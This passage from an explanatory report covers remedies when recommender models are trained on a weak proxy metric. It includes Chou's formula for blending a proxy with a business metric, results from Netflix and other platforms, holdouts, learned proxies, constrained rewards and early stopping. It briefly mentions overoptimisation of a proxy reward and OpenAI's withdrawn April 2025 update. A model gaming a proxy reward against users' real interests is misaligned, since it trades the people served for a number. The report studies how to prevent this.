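The company launches if the blended effect is significantly above zero. The best weight a is the one that gives the largest expected gain in the business metric. For reasonably large tests, the two weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ × Γ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the two metrics, which the company estimates from past tests, and Γ is the column of Σ for the business metric. Ω is the covariance of the metrics across users, n is the number of users per group, and z is the significance threshold (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test). The company then scales the weights to add up to 1.

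The formula works like a regression that predicts the true effect on the business metric from both estimates, with a penalty for noise. In a small test, the estimate for renewals is mostly noise, so a precise estimate for plays can be more informative. As n grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to the business metric, because plays add no information once the effect on renewals is estimated precisely. At any given n, a proxy gets more weight if the true effects on it vary more closely with those on the business metric.

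With the settings in Chou's simulations, the formula gives the proxy these weights:

| Effect-level correlation | 1,000 users per group | 5,000 users per group | 20,000 users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 93% | 37% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 9% | 2% |

In the simulations with a correlation of 0.8, the blended rule produced larger total gains than either metric alone at every test size. When a change had no effect on the business metric, a rule based on that metric launched it 5% of the time. A rule based on the proxy launched such changes more often. Unless the correlation was perfect, this error became more frequent as the tests grew, because larger tests are better at detecting proxy gains that have no business value. The blended rule made fewer of these mistakes as the tests grew.

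Chou applied the method to the Netflix programme where clicks were the proxy and plays were the goal. About 60% of the variants had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. At the median test size of five million users per group, the best blend of the two metrics put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about two million users per group, all the weight was on clicks, and at 25 million about 90% was on plays. These weights depend on each metric's units, so 52% doesn't mean that clicks determine half of the decision. The blend had the highest expected return at every test size in the data, and clicks alone always had a higher expected return than plays alone. Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to 15 past tests, not from a live comparison of the rules.

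The video service can use the same formula if it assumes that true effects on plays have a standard deviation of 1.6%, in which case the best of 100 versions would typically raise plays by 4%. With each metric measured in standard deviations of its true effects, plays get about two-thirds of the weight if the effect-level correlation is 0.8, and about 7% if it is 0.1. The service would launch the new version at a correlation of 0.8 but not at 0.1. Blending therefore depends on a good estimate of the correlation from other tests, and it does not improve the reward the model trains on.

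### Choosing a remedy

| Choice | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or longer test | Effect too small or slow to detect | Traffic and time | Tested live |
| Holdout | Combined or delayed effects of many launches | Some members miss improvements for months | Used live on several platforms |
| New proxy learned from experiments | Weak effect-level correlation | An archive of long tests | Tested mainly on past experiments, with some live tests of new rewards |
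| Constraint or lower weight on the proxy | Harm to other goals | Smaller proxy gains and more tuning | Tested live, mostly on engagement |
| Earlier stopping | Overoptimisation | Possible loss of real gains | Tested in simulations and used in practice |
| Abandoning the target | No useful link, or clear harm | Loss of whatever value the target had | Tested live in chronological feeds |

A larger test is the right choice if the existing one could not have detected a worthwhile gain. With the weak link in the example, even a year-long test would need most of the service's members. Chou shows that companies with poor proxies should run fewer and larger tests than companies with good ones.

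A holdout can be more practical because small effects add up. If the service launches ten versions that each add 0.025 points, and the gains don't overlap, the total is 0.25 points. Keeping about 115,000 members on the old model and comparing them with everyone else would give an 80% chance of detecting that total, but would not show which launches helped. Sigerson and colleagues also note that maintaining old versions takes engineering work, and that the new version often keeps changing during a long test. Their participants still thought that even a few long tests were often worth the effort, because they let a company check a surrogate.

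A better proxy addresses the cause of the problem in the example. Jeunen (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, used past tests at ShareChat to learn metrics that could match the north star's statistical power with as little as 12% of the sample. Jeunen warns that a metric with higher average sensitivity may still miss just as many real effects. Netflix went on to use the new proxy behind the estimated 33% gain in its experimentation platform, which had computed it for 257 tests by the time Chou and colleagues wrote their paper.

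A company should first check whether its archive of past tests can support the choice of a proxy. Provenzano recommends three low-effort checks: how many equally influential tests the archive is equivalent to, whether shared sampling error indicates proxy quality, and how well the chosen proxy performs on tests that were not used to choose it. In the last check at Zalando, using the same customers to make each decision and to measure its payoff raised the apparent success of the uncorrected ranking method from 0.25 to 0.56 on a correlation scale.

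Those results concern metrics for judging tests, but live experiments have also tested changes to the training reward. At YouTube, the agents added a signal of whether a user was actively engaged with the site, and a YouTube-wide business metric rose by 0.05%, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.08%. Retuning four settings of the reward produced a similar gain. These tests come closer than Kuaishou's to isolating the effect of the reward, although Wang, Wu and colleagues report successful launches and don't name the metrics. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm at ShareChat that chooses the weights on different signals to maximise the north star, and reports that live experiments supported the approach. At Netflix, Pan and colleagues also advise refining the reward when a better model gives flat results,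 but they publish no figures on the effect of doing so.

If the proxy is useful but training on it damages something else, a constraint may be enough. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained a Kuaishou model to raise watch time while staying close to models that encouraged likes, follows and shares. In live tests it beat the alternatives on both watch time and interactions, though both are still measures of engagement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes the opposite change at Pinterest, where removing estimated user value from the reward and leaving only estimated revenue exposed a trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction. Meta's chatbot test also compared several reward weights, but Meta did not publish a result for retention.

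Stopping training earlier helps only if the true objective rises before it falls. It will not strengthen a link between the proxy and the objective that was weak from the start. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that ends training after several consecutive falls in an evaluation score and keeps the best earlier version. The video service can't use the proxy for that score, and renewals arrive too slowly, so it would need an independent measure such as a satisfaction survey.

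Abandoning the target is the most drastic choice. OpenAI did something close to this when it withdrew its April 2025 update, and the chronological feed tests show how much a platform can lose by giving up engagement ranking. The video service's A/B test compares two models that both trained on completed plays, so it can't show that members would be equally happy with a home screen that ignored completed plays. The service can keep its current model and try a different reward in the next round of tests.
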